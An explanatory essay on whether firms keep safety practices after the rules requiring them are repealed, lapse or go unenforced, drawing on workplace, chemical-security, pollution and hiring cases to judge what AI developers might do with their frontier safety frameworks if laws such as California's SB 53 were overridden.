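# Do safety practices persist after the requirement behind them is lifted?

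## What it means to lift a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a duty to carry out a practice, such as keeping solvent vapour in a workshop below a set level or vetting the people who enter a chemical plant, enforced by a penalty or by the loss of a payment or licence. Governments and courts lift such requirements fairly often, and firms must then choose whether to continue the practice. A practice persists if a firm continues it after the requirement is lifted. Persistence can be partial, since a firm may keep one part of a practice and drop another. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence too. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large AI developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill summary kept by the news organisation CalMatters, and members of Congress have drafted bills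 that would override such state laws.

### How requirements end

The simplest way to lift a safety requirement is for the legislature or agency that made it to repeal it. In November 2026, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration issued five final rules removing requirements that it considers no longer applicable, according to EHS Today's *5 Final Rules Issued for Mine Safety* (2026). If the agency is right, those repeals cannot show whether safety practices persist, because the requirements no longer imposed a duty on firms. Other repeals target rules that still bind employers. By July 2026, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US workplace regulator, was moving to roll back a ladder safety regulation at industry's request, according to Boyle (2026) in *After Industry Request, OSHA Moves to Roll Back Ladder Safety Regulation*. A year earlier, the agency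 had proposed a long list of other changes, including some affecting respirator fit-testing and chemical exposure, according to Sabitoni (2026) in *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee*. A proposal does not lift a requirement until it is final, though employers who follow the news may start to relax their practices earlier.

A sunset is a date written into a rule on which the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme that made high-risk chemical plants keep approved security plans, lapsed in this way on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but two days before the deadline, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). Senator Rand Paul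 objected that the programme burdened business and duplicated the work of other agencies. So a sunset can lift a requirement that most legislators want to keep. That makes sunsets useful evidence on whether safety practices persist, and in one respect better evidence than repeals. Agencies may choose to repeal the rules that firms have already outgrown or most dislike, but a rule that lapses through a missed deadline is much less likely to have been selected for those reasons.

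Courts lift requirements too, often for reasons that have little to do with whether the practice does any good. In 1989 OSHA reviewed its limits on workers' exposure to 428 toxic substances. By OSHA's count (1993), it lowered 212 limits, set limits for 164 substances it had not regulated before, left 51 unchanged and raised one. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, sued. According to the appeals court's opinion, their complaints covered both the agency's procedure and its findings on particular substances. The court struck down the new limits on 7 July 1992. A rule's age gives it little protection in court. In 2026 Exxon Mobil's challenge to a $691 fine ended a national workplace rule on mental health that had stood for 25 years (Guillén, 2026, *How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule*). The judges cited the end of Chevron deference,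 the doctrine under which courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains explicit preemptive language, from implied preemption, where it does not. The requirements firms face afterwards depend on whether the federal law imposes its own duty or leaves a gap. A draft bill of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

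Under non-enforcement, the written rule remains but nobody checks for breaches or penalises them. A regulator may announce this as policy, or may simply lose its inspectors, in which case the change has no clear date. OSHA's 1989 exposure limits stayed in print for three months after enforcement ended. Clark (1993), in *Compliance and Enforcement Activities Affected by the PELs Decision*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, explains that a stay of the court's order let the agency keep enforcing the limits for more than eight months after it lost the case. Enforcement stopped on 23 March 1993, and OSHA amended the printed regulation on 30 June. A before-and-after comparison could therefore use the date of the court's decision, the end of enforcement or the amendment.

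Employers still faced some legal pressure. American law also puts a general duty on them to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and Clark told inspectors that they could still consider citing a firm under it. Inspectors would first have to consult the regional administrator and solicitor, and they would have to prove the hazard without relying on the 1989 limits. If they couldn't prove it, they were to write to the employer and recommend the stricter levels anyway. A firm that still kept its air as clean in 1994 as the 1989 rule had required might therefore have been acting out of conviction or out of concern about the remaining legal duty.

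Authorities sometimes withdraw a rule before it takes effect. This is a separate case because firms have acted only in anticipation of the rule. *Trump OSHA Is Undoing Plans to Boost Workplace Heat Protections* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, points to a current example, and Washington State's voters repealed an ergonomics rule before the state had begun to enforce it. Part of the exposure-limits case also belongs here. Until the end of 1993, employers could meet the limits by any reasonable mix of methods, including respirators; only after that would they have needed engineering controls such as ventilation. A factory that had already installed ventilation when enforcement stopped was therefore ahead of its deadline. Firms that act early are probably the ones that minded the rule least, so what they do next is a poor guide to how reluctant firms would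 behave.

### Rule, practice and outcome

The rule is the legal text and its penalties. The practice is what the firm does, and the outcome is what the rule was meant to change, such as injuries, infections, or thefts of dangerous chemicals. All three can change over very different timescales.

Until the chemical-security programme expired, facilities sent the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the names of people seeking access, and CISA checked about 9,000 a month against the federal terrorist watchlist. Four months after the checks ended, CISA estimated that facilities had made access decisions on about 36,000 people without them. Over the life of the programme, the vetting had found somewhat more than ten people with possible terrorist ties. CISA argued that it would likely have caught another in those four months, but that looks too high given how few it had found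 over several years, and few of those people would have gone on to attack anything. Years could pass without an incident whether or not the vetting was worth having. A quiet period after a rule is lifted is therefore weak evidence that firms have kept up their precautions or that the precautions were useless.

Records of harm can also be misleading in the other direction. If the lifted rule required firms to report accidents, the number of recorded accidents may fall because firms have stopped reporting them.

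"The practice" also needs a careful definition, since a single requirement usually covers several. The Congressional Research Service expected that after the sunset, plants might keep their barriers, lighting and detection equipment, but that some might stop paying the trained staff who watch the monitors and respond to alarms. A survey that counted only perimeter cameras would record full persistence at a site where nobody was watching the screens. Plants could not continue the watchlist checks, because CISA had closed the portal for submitting names, but they could still run credit checks and other background searches themselves.

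### The share of the gain kept

To compare cases one needs a common measure. Let B be the level of the practice before the rule, D its level during the rule and A its level after. The share of the gain kept is

(A − B) / (D − B)

The share of a practice's rise that persists is the part still present after the rule is lifted, divided by the full rise while the rule was in force. In an invented example, 40% of firms test their equipment every month before a rule requires it, 80% do so during the rule, and 50% after its repeal. The rise was 40 percentage points, of which 10 remain, so the share is 10/40, or 0.25.

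A value near 1 would mean that firms kept almost everything the rule had added. A value near 0 means that the practice has returned to about its old level, so in the example 40% of firms would still test. A value below 0 means that the practice has fallen below its old level. If only 30% of firms tested after the repeal, the share would be −0.25, which would raise the question of whether the rule had damaged something that existed before it, such as a habit or a sense of professional duty. Values above 1 are possible if a practice keeps spreading after the rule has gone. The measure is unreliable if the rule changed little in the first place. With 78% of firms testing before the rule, 80% during it and 79% after, the share is 0.5, but a survey error of one percentage point could move it to 0 or 1.

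Much of the difficulty is in establishing B, the baseline share of firms that followed the practice before the requirement. Suppose a study reports only that a practice fell from 80% of firms to 50% after a repeal. The share kept would be 0.57 with a baseline of 10%, 0.25 with a baseline of 40%, and 0 with a baseline of 50%. Measuring the baseline too late also distorts the result, because firms often start to comply before a rule begins. If use of the practice had already risen from 40% to 60% when the baseline was measured, the formula would give −0.5, wrongly implying that the practice had fallen below its original level.

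The chemical-security programme lacks even the later figures. The Department of Homeland Security said that facilities had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the programme, and Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* repeats that number in reporting on the roughly 3,300 plants released from the rules. The article gives no matching figure for the period afterwards, and it is hard to see where one would come from. In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA encourages plants to maintain their measures but announces that it will no longer inspect them or require them to submit information. The requirement and the means of observing the practice therefore ended on the same day. This problem is common across the subject, and it probably tilts the evidence towards fields where someone else was already collecting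 data, for example through a hospital database or a university survey.

A background trend can also be mistaken for persistence. Monthly testing might have spread without the rule, because the equipment got cheaper or a trade association recommended it. If it would have reached 50% of firms by the later date anyway, then the 0.25 in the invented example is due entirely to the trend, and the rule had no lasting effect. Researchers can check for such a trend by looking at firms that were never under the rule.

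A comparison group that kept the rule helps separate the effect of the repeal from the effects of other events around the same time. Suppose a recession hit in the year of the repeal, and testing also fell from 80% to 60% in a neighbouring state that kept the rule. Then 20 of the 30 points lost in the first state probably reflect the recession. Adding them back raises the after-level to 70% and the share from 0.25 to 0.75. This correction assumes that the recession affected both states equally, which one can partly check by seeing whether their testing rates moved together in earlier years.

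Occasionally a requirement is lifted for one group and kept for another. Some American states and territories run their own workplace-safety programmes, and the court's 1992 decision did not directly bind them. Clark listed twelve, including California and Michigan, that planned to keep enforcing the 1989 exposure limits, and eleven that were going back to the older ones. States that chose to keep the stricter limits may well differ from the rest in other ways. But some states' own laws required them to follow OSHA, so part of the split had nothing to do with local opinion about chemicals, which makes this comparison more trustworthy than most. A company with plants in both groups of states might still run all of them to the stricter limit. The two groups would then look alike, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

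### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Much of the content consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, in which the developer responds with a given safeguard if tests show that a model has a given dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a fairly typical example, sorts risks into tiers. A model reaches one threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests capabilities before release to see whether a model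 may have reached a new tier, and if the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. Security measures such as encryption and limits on staff access protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The company also reports its test results for each model, investigates safety incidents and notifies the authorities of those that the law makes reportable. It commits less firmly to outside review, stating that it "may" seek input from independent experts. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

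Companies began to publish these documents in 2023, before any law required them, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as voluntary. OpenAI now has two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its older Preparedness Framework covers, according to OpenAI (2026), internal practices that go beyond current law. It is hard to tell from the documents whether a repeal would affect only the first, since the same staff and tests may serve both. Older cases from other industries offer better evidence. When a safety requirement is lifted, how much of the safety gain do firms keep, and which practices? And what should we then expect of AI developers if legislators repeal or override the laws behind their frameworks, or if nobody enforces those laws?

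## The case that practices lapse when they become optional

Many economists expect that when a safety practice is no longer required, most and perhaps all of the firms that adopted it under the rule will drop it. Regulators require a practice because too few firms were doing it, and too few were doing it because it cost them more than it brought in. The practice still costs them more than it brings in after the requirement is lifted, so they have no financial reason to continue.

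### The compliance inequality

The model behind this view comes from the work of the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other, in which people offend when they expect to gain more than they would by obeying, given the punishment and the chance of conviction. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker wanted to find the levels of punishment and detection that minimise society's total loss, including the cost of fighting crime.

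Applied to a firm deciding whether to continue a safety practice, the model gives a simple inequality. The firm continues if

recurring cost < private benefit + (chance of being caught × fine) + outside pressure

The recurring cost is what the firm spends to keep the practice going, such as on staff time or testing. The private benefit is what the practice is worth to the firm. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught times the fine. Outside pressure is whatever the firm would lose through customers, insurers or lenders if it dropped the practice.

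Suppose a chemical plant spends $100,000 a year testing its emergency valves. The tests save it $40,000 by preventing stoppages. If it skipped them, it would face an expected penalty of $50,000 and pay $20,000 more in insurance premiums. Testing is therefore worth $110,000 to the plant, so it tests. If the legislature repeals the rule requiring the tests, the penalty disappears and testing is worth only $60,000, so the plant stops. The harm a failed valve would do to the neighbours affects this decision only to the extent that the plant would pay for it through fines or premiums.

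The same arithmetic applies to non-enforcement. An expected penalty of 50 could be a 10% chance of a fine of 500. If the regulator loses half its inspectors and the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty falls to 25 and the total to 85. The plant stops testing even though the statute hasn't changed. It would stop once the chance fell below 8%, well before inspections ended.

The model also predicts that the share of the gain kept will be 0 once the penalty is removed. Plants that would test without a penalty belong to the baseline. The rule changes behavior only at plants where testing is worth its cost with the penalty but not without it, so all of those plants stop testing when the penalty is lifted. One of them would continue only if the costs or benefits of testing had changed while the rule was in force, for example because the plant had already paid for equipment that makes each further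 test cheap.

### Why competition makes it harder to continue

Some managers care about safety for its own sake, and the value they place on it can be added to the right-hand side. Suppose the plant's owner would pay 45 a year just to know that the valves work. The total without a penalty is then 105, which is more than the 100 that testing costs, so the plant keeps testing. But its rivals have stopped, each of them is saving 100, and some cut their prices. If the plant loses 10 a year in profit on lost orders, continuing to test costs it 110, and the owner stops. The owner didn't face that loss while the rule applied to every plant.

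Lifting a requirement can remove the penalty for stopping a practice and also raise the cost of continuing it. Each firm that stops makes continuing a little more expensive for the rest, so the effect reinforces itself. The practice needn't fall below its level before the rule existed, though, because rivals were just as free to skip the tests then.

Firms often share a reputation with their rivals, which weakens reputation as a reason to keep up optional practices. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. A firm that cuts corners then keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the damage. The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do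 with it.

The competition argument also implies that a firm can sincerely want a rule to stay and still drop the practice when the rule goes, because it values the rule for binding its rivals. Sunstein (2019), in *Why Companies Reject Trump's Deregulation Theology*, observed that companies often did not welcome deregulation meant to help them, and in some cases strenuously opposed it. Four large carmakers sided with California in its plan to keep tightening vehicle standards, according to E&E News' *Some industries see Trump's rule killing going too far*. Such support for a rule is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that firms would keep up the practice without it.

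The argument is weaker where a practice costs little compared with the price of the product, or where a few firms dominate a market and can watch one another. Firms could also agree to keep the practice, but antitrust law often restricts the penalties an industry association can impose on members who break such an agreement.

### A panel of strategy researchers

In October 2019, MIT Sloan Management Review put almost exactly this question to a panel of academics in business, economics and management (listed in the digest *The Best of This Week*, 25 October 2019). It noted that the United States had rolled back regulations in areas including emissions standards and clean water, then asked panellists to agree or disagree with a prediction, rate their confidence and add a short comment. The prediction was, "Companies will decide to voluntarily adhere to rules that closely resemble the original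 standards."

Of the 22 panellists, 14 disagreed (four of them strongly), five were neutral and three agreed. Those who disagreed were more confident, with an average rating of 8.0 against 6.3 for those who agreed.

Barry Nalebuff of Yale argued that firms that wanted to keep the standards wouldn't have hired lobbyists to weaken them. That is a good point about those that lobbied for weaker standards, but it leaves out the firms that lobbied the other way. A firm might also oppose a rule to escape the paperwork and inspections while being fairly content with the practice.

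Richard Holden of the University of New South Wales thought that voluntary compliance would put firms at a competitive disadvantage unless something such as an industry standard coordinated them. He thought state law could also play a crucial role. Meghan Busse of Northwestern argued that competition often stops firms from taking costly environmental steps even when they want to, so they need rules that constrain everyone equally.

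Lori Rosenkopf of the University of Pennsylvania argued that self-regulation works better when an industry offers it as a replacement for rules still in force, or when regulators lack the technical expertise to do the job. After a rollback, the industry has no rules left to negotiate away, and she expected even good-faith efforts to weaken as firms dropped out. Her exception for fields that regulators don't understand well might apply to AI, but it was about self-regulation in general, and she did not extend it to what happens after a repeal.

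The three who agreed cited money already spent on compliance, customers who care about the environment, and the carmakers' preference for a single strict standard.

This vote is expert opinion without supporting data, and it is mostly about environmental rules. Pollution controls are close to the least likely practices to persist, since most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the firm. A practice that protects a firm's own workers or machinery benefits the firm more, and the panel might have voted differently on it. The prediction was also vague about how many companies had to comply, and for how long. Rajshree Agarwal of the University of Maryland disagreed with it because she expected "huge variation" between firms, while Anita McGahan of the University of Toronto voted neutral because she expected some firms to comply and others not to. The 14 votes therefore can't be read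 as 14 forecasts that nearly every firm would stop.

### What firms do when they promise to regulate themselves

Better evidence comes from programmes in which firms publicly commit to a practice that no law requires. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines the best known of these, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, as public opinion of chemical companies was collapsing, and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices on matters such as process safety and pollution prevention, which specified the functions firms had to perform but let them choose their own targets. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach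 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody checked the assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and between 130 and 160 of them took part in the programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and industry. The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in their sector.

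Members did not clean up faster than non-members. The firm-level estimates imply that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme provided a "smoke screen" that made all members look alike and took pressure off the worst of them.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. It disappears in a stricter test that compares each firm with itself over time, although that test can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look more polluting. The safer conclusion is that the programme brought no visible benefit on this measure. The codes also covered more than toxic releases, so members might have improved in areas that these data don't measure, such as emergency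 planning.

The nuclear industry provides a contrast. After the Three Mile Island accident, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox, drawing on earlier work by Joseph Rees, describe the institute as highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. A federal regulator backed the institute, which twice passed its assessments to the regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. Nuclear operators were also few and faced less competition, so one can't attribute the institute's success to the threat of sanctions alone.

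The chemical industry eventually reached a similar conclusion about its own programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta called the later programme's compulsory auditing remarkable. King attributes success in such programmes to outside coercion and impartial checks on compliance in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

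Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. These firms are expected to audit themselves systematically from then on. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that regulators then inspected these facilities less, yet the facilities' compliance with the Clean Air Act improved. This doesn't show that voluntary effort is enough on its own, because the underlying law still applied to every facility, and earlier studies had found that firms were more likely to report themselves when they had reason to fear an inspection.

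In a 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel asked which firms follow through on such commitments. Using data on American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003, they found that firms followed through more where regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less if they had poor compliance records. Both results fit the inequality. But firms were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits badly, because under the simple model a threat should only help. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on firms' own sense of duty but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

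These studies show that a public commitment to a practice, even one signed by a chief executive, is poor evidence of the practice unless somebody is checking. This matters after a repeal because a firm that intends to relax its practices will often announce that it remains committed to safety. The studies don't observe a repeal, however, since Responsible Care was never compulsory and the EPA's policy operated under a law that remained in force.

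### Firms that do more than the rules require

Many firms do more than the rules require, although unrequired safety work should be rare if firms do only what pays. American pulp and paper mills, for example, have discharged only about half of the organic waste that their permits allowed.

Many mills discharge less than their limits allow, but much of this is a response to enforcement. Discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that aimed exactly at its limit would often exceed it by accident. Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that many mills already below their limits cut their discharges further when regulators issued a fine, even if it went to another mill. A mill running at half its limit may be keeping a margin of safety against fines, and it would have no reason to keep that margin if the regulator stopped issuing them. Counting such mills as voluntarily cutting their discharges would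 overstate how much of the reduction would survive a repeal.

But enforcement doesn't explain everything. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half during the years King and Lenox studied, although the law behind their data required plants only to report their releases, not to cut them. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, which correspond to outside pressure and private benefit in the inequality. Other environmental laws must account for part of the fall, but if Lenox is even roughly right, the two terms that remain after a repeal can be large.

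However, the public could put pressure on chemical plants partly because the government made them disclose what they released. If a repeal also ends disclosure, customers and campaigners can no longer see whether plants keep up the practice, so outside pressure shrinks along with the penalty. In the valve example, the insurer might no longer know whether the plant tests, and the total could fall from 60 towards 40.

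A more general weakness is that the inequality can fit almost any result. If a firm keeps a practice after repeal, a defender of the model can always say that the private benefit must have been larger than it seemed. The model is worth testing only if researchers estimate its terms in advance. It then predicts that firms will first drop practices with high recurring costs and little value to the firm, especially those that outsiders cannot observe.

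## The case that practices outlast the rule

People who expect safety practices to persist argue that years of compliance change a practice's costs and benefits. The prediction that firms will keep none of the safety gain assumes that these stay the same. By the time a legislature repeals a rule, firms have bought equipment, trained staff and redesigned products, and their insurers, neighbours and foreign customers may expect the practice. Each of these changes makes firms more likely to keep some practices but not others.

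### Money already spent

Ashish Arora of Duke University, a member of the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, expected that many firms would not change, because they had already invested in products and processes that met the original standards.

Suppose that in the valve example, $70,000 of the plant's $100,000 a year is the price of automatic testing equipment, spread over a ten-year life, and the other $30,000 is the cost of running it. After the repeal, the tests are still worth $60,000 a year to the plant. It can't recover the equipment's price by stopping, so it weighs the $60,000 benefit against the $30,000 running cost and keeps testing. It would do so even if its insurer lost interest and the benefit fell to $40,000.

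When the equipment wears out, though, the plant would have to pay the full $100,000 again, so it stops testing. A survey might therefore find every plant still testing two years after the repeal and none testing after twelve. Sunk costs help preserve practices that firms pay for mostly at the start, such as ventilation and machine guards. They do little to preserve inspections or air sampling, which cost about as much every year, and they have no effect at firms that enter the industry after the repeal.

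Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, who voted against the prediction, accepted that little might change where firms had already paid the fixed costs, but he thought they would have less incentive to operate to the old standard. Experience at American coal plants supports this.

### Pollution controls that plants stopped running

Selective catalytic reduction can remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from a power plant's exhaust. The plant injects ammonia ahead of a catalyst, which turns the oxides into nitrogen and water. From 1999, plants in a growing number of eastern states had to hold an allowance for each ton of these oxides they emitted in the summer smog season. Partly in response, the number of coal-fired units with this equipment in those states rose from 6 in 1998 to 250 in 2014.

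The programmes didn't require anyone to run the equipment, so the penalty for leaving it idle was the price of an allowance. McNevin (2015), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, found that this price fell from $6,650 a ton in January 2009 to less than $100 by August 2011, and stayed below that until the end of 2014. McNevin assumed that removing a ton of nitrogen oxides takes a ton of ammonia, which cost about $470. That is probably too much ammonia, because its molecules are lighter. A more realistic amount would cost roughly $170 to $270 for each ton of nitrogen oxides removed, still well above the price of an allowance.

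Many owners ran their pollution controls less. McNevin estimated that this released over 290,000 tons of avoidable nitrogen oxides in the summers of 2010 to 2014. The paper lists emission rates for five units before they installed the equipment, in their best season with it, and in 2014. If the best season represents the level during the rule, one unit kept 64% of its reduction and two kept 26% and 9%. The other two had slightly higher rates than before installation. The average plant probably kept more of its reduction, because a unit's best season overstates its usual performance under the rule, and because McNevin drew mostly on the region's largest emitters, where badly run controls are likely to be overrepresented.

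Cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity were also hurting coal plants at the time. But plants whose operating permits effectively required them to use the equipment kept their emissions low in the same market. In Pennsylvania and New York, by contrast, every operating unit with the equipment had cut back on using it by 2014. The problem was familiar to the EPA, whose *EGU NOx Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2017) listed restarting inactive equipment among the ways to reduce emissions. In the 2020s the agency was still blaming cheap credits for idle equipment, according to Gulf Times.

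Owners had already paid for the equipment, but they still needed a reason to pay to run it. Removing nitrogen oxides mainly benefits people downwind, so once emission allowances were cheap, even a modest ammonia bill was enough to make owners stop.

Power companies reacted differently when the government reconsidered its limits on mercury from the same kind of plant. The industry had fought those limits in court, as E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* recounts. Yet in July 2018 the Clean Energy Group, other industry associations and two unions asked the EPA to leave them in place (Clean Energy Group, 2018). By then companies had spent more than $18 billion on compliance, and the controls were installed and running. But in many cases state commissions were still deciding whether utilities could charge customers for the equipment and its upkeep. According to Bloomberg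 Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018), American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others wanted the rule kept because they could not recoup the money.

A utility can presumably justify charging customers for an expense more easily if the law requires it, so some of these companies might have switched the controls off after a repeal. But they came to defend the rule because they had already spent the money, which may make repeal less likely.

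### Routine and professional habit

Managers rarely reconsider every practice each year. A firm that has complied for a decade has safety staff, written procedures and a training schedule, and these continue until someone decides to cut them. Safety staff also belong to a profession with its own standards. *Beyond Compliance*, an article by a safety professional in Occupational Health & Safety, argues that voluntary standards such as ISO 45001 and ANSI/ASSP Z10 often exceed what governments require. These standards set out how a firm should plan, check and improve its safety work. They don't depend on any particular regulation, so a safety manager can still cite them after a repeal.

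The best causal evidence that a temporary rule can change a firm's habits comes from hiring. Under an American executive order of 1965, large federal contractors had to make active efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms regularly gained and lost contracts, so the duty began and ended at different times for different employers. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used these differences in timing to estimate the duty's effect on workplaces from 1978 to 2004. The duty raised the black share of a workplace's employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points in its first five years, and the share rose by a further 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. For a workplace regulated for only five years, the total gain five years after the duty ended would be about twice the gain made under it.

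Miller attributes the lasting gains partly to better methods of judging applicants. An employer that has hired personnel specialists, developed job tests or built links with schools can keep using them at little extra cost. Miller also found that the gains lasted just as well at firms that never won another contract, which suggests that employers weren't just preparing for their next one.

This is strong evidence that a practice can persist when it turns out to be useful to the firm. It applies less directly to safety practices that remain a net cost. Miller measured who worked at each firm, not whether the firm still wrote the yearly affirmative action plans that the order required. A firm could easily have dropped the plans while keeping the better hiring methods. Federal law also continued to ban racial discrimination at all but the smallest firms. The result isn't settled either, since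 earlier work by Kurtulus, using some of the same data, found that the regulation had a much smaller effect while it applied.

Tasks that staff have built into their ordinary work, such as a check that operators make before starting a machine, should persist out of habit. Separate activities with their own budgets are easier to cut, especially after the people who ran them leave. Preston McAfee, another panellist, expected some firms to keep their processes at first but most to eventually stop spending money on standards they no longer had to meet.

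### Expecting the rule to return

A firm may also keep a practice because it expects to need it again. Tom Lyon of the University of Michigan, who voted neutral, thought large multinationals such as carmakers would stay close to the old standards partly because they expected a later government to restore them. Scott Stern, who also voted neutral, expected the same of industries with long planning cycles and global markets.

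Without the automatic equipment, the valve plant would save $40,000 a year by stopping its tests after the repeal. If the owner thinks the rule might return in four years, the saving until then is $160,000. The plant should keep testing if

yearly saving × years until the rule might return < chance that it returns × cost of rebuilding

If rebuilding the testing programme would cost $400,000 and the rule has a 50% chance of returning, the expected cost of rebuilding is $200,000 and the plant keeps testing. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $120,000 and the plant stops. Firms therefore have this reason to keep practices that are slow or expensive to rebuild, such as a specialist team or a product design. They can drop paperwork and routine sampling at little risk because they can resume them within weeks.

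Expecting the rule to return can even make firms act faster, because a mining company that expects strict rules in four years has a reason to dig now. Stern thought that industries such as mining, where firms can gain from a temporary opportunity or do things that can't be undone, were much more likely to exploit weaker standards.

Carmakers have since tested the panel's favourite example. In July 2025, a new federal law cut the fine for missing fuel-economy standards to zero (the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, 2025). By September, General Motors was cutting electric-vehicle production plans at two factories and refitting a third to build petrol pickups, while Ford was moving money from a cancelled electric sports utility vehicle into combustion models (The Star's *Emissions rollback to gift Detroit carmakers billions*, 2025).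 General Motors' finance chief told investors that the end of the fines would save money "for sure" (Safe Climate Campaign's *Detroits Carmakers to Save Billions in Trump Emissions Rollback*, 2025). Ford later wrote off $19.5 billion invested in electric-vehicle and battery plants (E&E News' *Trump made it easier to build gas guzzlers. Will Detroit bite?*).

The law that changed the fines also ended a $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars, and sales disappointed. Carmakers haven't abandoned the technology, and Ford still plans a line of electric trucks for 2027 starting at $30,000, according to KTVZ. But carmakers began redirecting investment within months, even though their planning cycles are among the longest in manufacturing.

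They did so while expecting the rules to change again. The industry's alliance had warned the EPA that repealing its tailpipe standards entirely could worsen "policy swings in future administrations", according to Inside Climate News' *The First Casualty of Trump's Climate Action Repeal*. Carmakers apparently wanted a moderate rule that would last.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

Timothy Simcoe of Boston University, another panellist, expected California to succeed in keeping a stricter standard for car emissions. A firm that sells in several jurisdictions may find it more expensive to design and certify separate versions of a product than to build every unit to the strictest rule. In that case, the firm would keep building to that rule even if another jurisdiction repealed its own.

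This argument is strongest for features built into a product. It is much weaker for workplace practices, because a company can ventilate its factory in one state but not in another without redesigning its product. It also applies only to firms that sell in the market with the strict rules. American pulp mills, which sold mostly at home, were less exposed than Canadian exporters to European demands for paper made without chlorine.

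The stricter jurisdiction must also be able to enforce its rule. In 2023 the main manufacturers of heavy trucks agreed, in the Clean Truck Partnership, to follow a series of California's emissions regulations. Four of them control up to 99% of the American market, according to the Federal Trade Commission, so the state's standards could have shaped trucks across the country. In 2025 Congress overturned two of the state's truck rules. California argued that the agreement still bound the companies, and the four sued (Overdrive, *Top truck makers sue CARB/California over enforcement of Clean Truck Partnership*). On 31 October a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the agreement (Transport Topics). The parties were still litigating in January 2026 (Law360, *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board*).

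The manufacturers may have had little choice about going to court. Daimler's American truck business said that California had told it to comply with the agreement while the federal government had told it to disregard it, according to CCJ's *OEMs win first round of CARB's Clean Truck lawsuit*. The FTC also investigated the agreement over antitrust concerns, and closed the investigation after the companies gave it written commitments. Preemption is a harder case for this argument than an ordinary repeal because it can remove all the state rules at once, leaving only foreign rules to set a stricter standard. When one state repeals its own rule, its neighbours' rules survive.

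### Liability, insurance and reputation

Firms also pay for some of the harm they cause, whatever the regulator does. In EHS Today's *Danger and Opportunity* (2025), Rick Fineman, an executive at a workers' compensation insurer, gives the example of two roofing companies with the same payroll. A standard premium of $1 million falls to $650,000 for the company with a strong safety record and rises to $2 million for the one with a poor one. Fineman also expects courts to treat some lapses, such as taking the guard off a punch press, as negligence even without a regulation.

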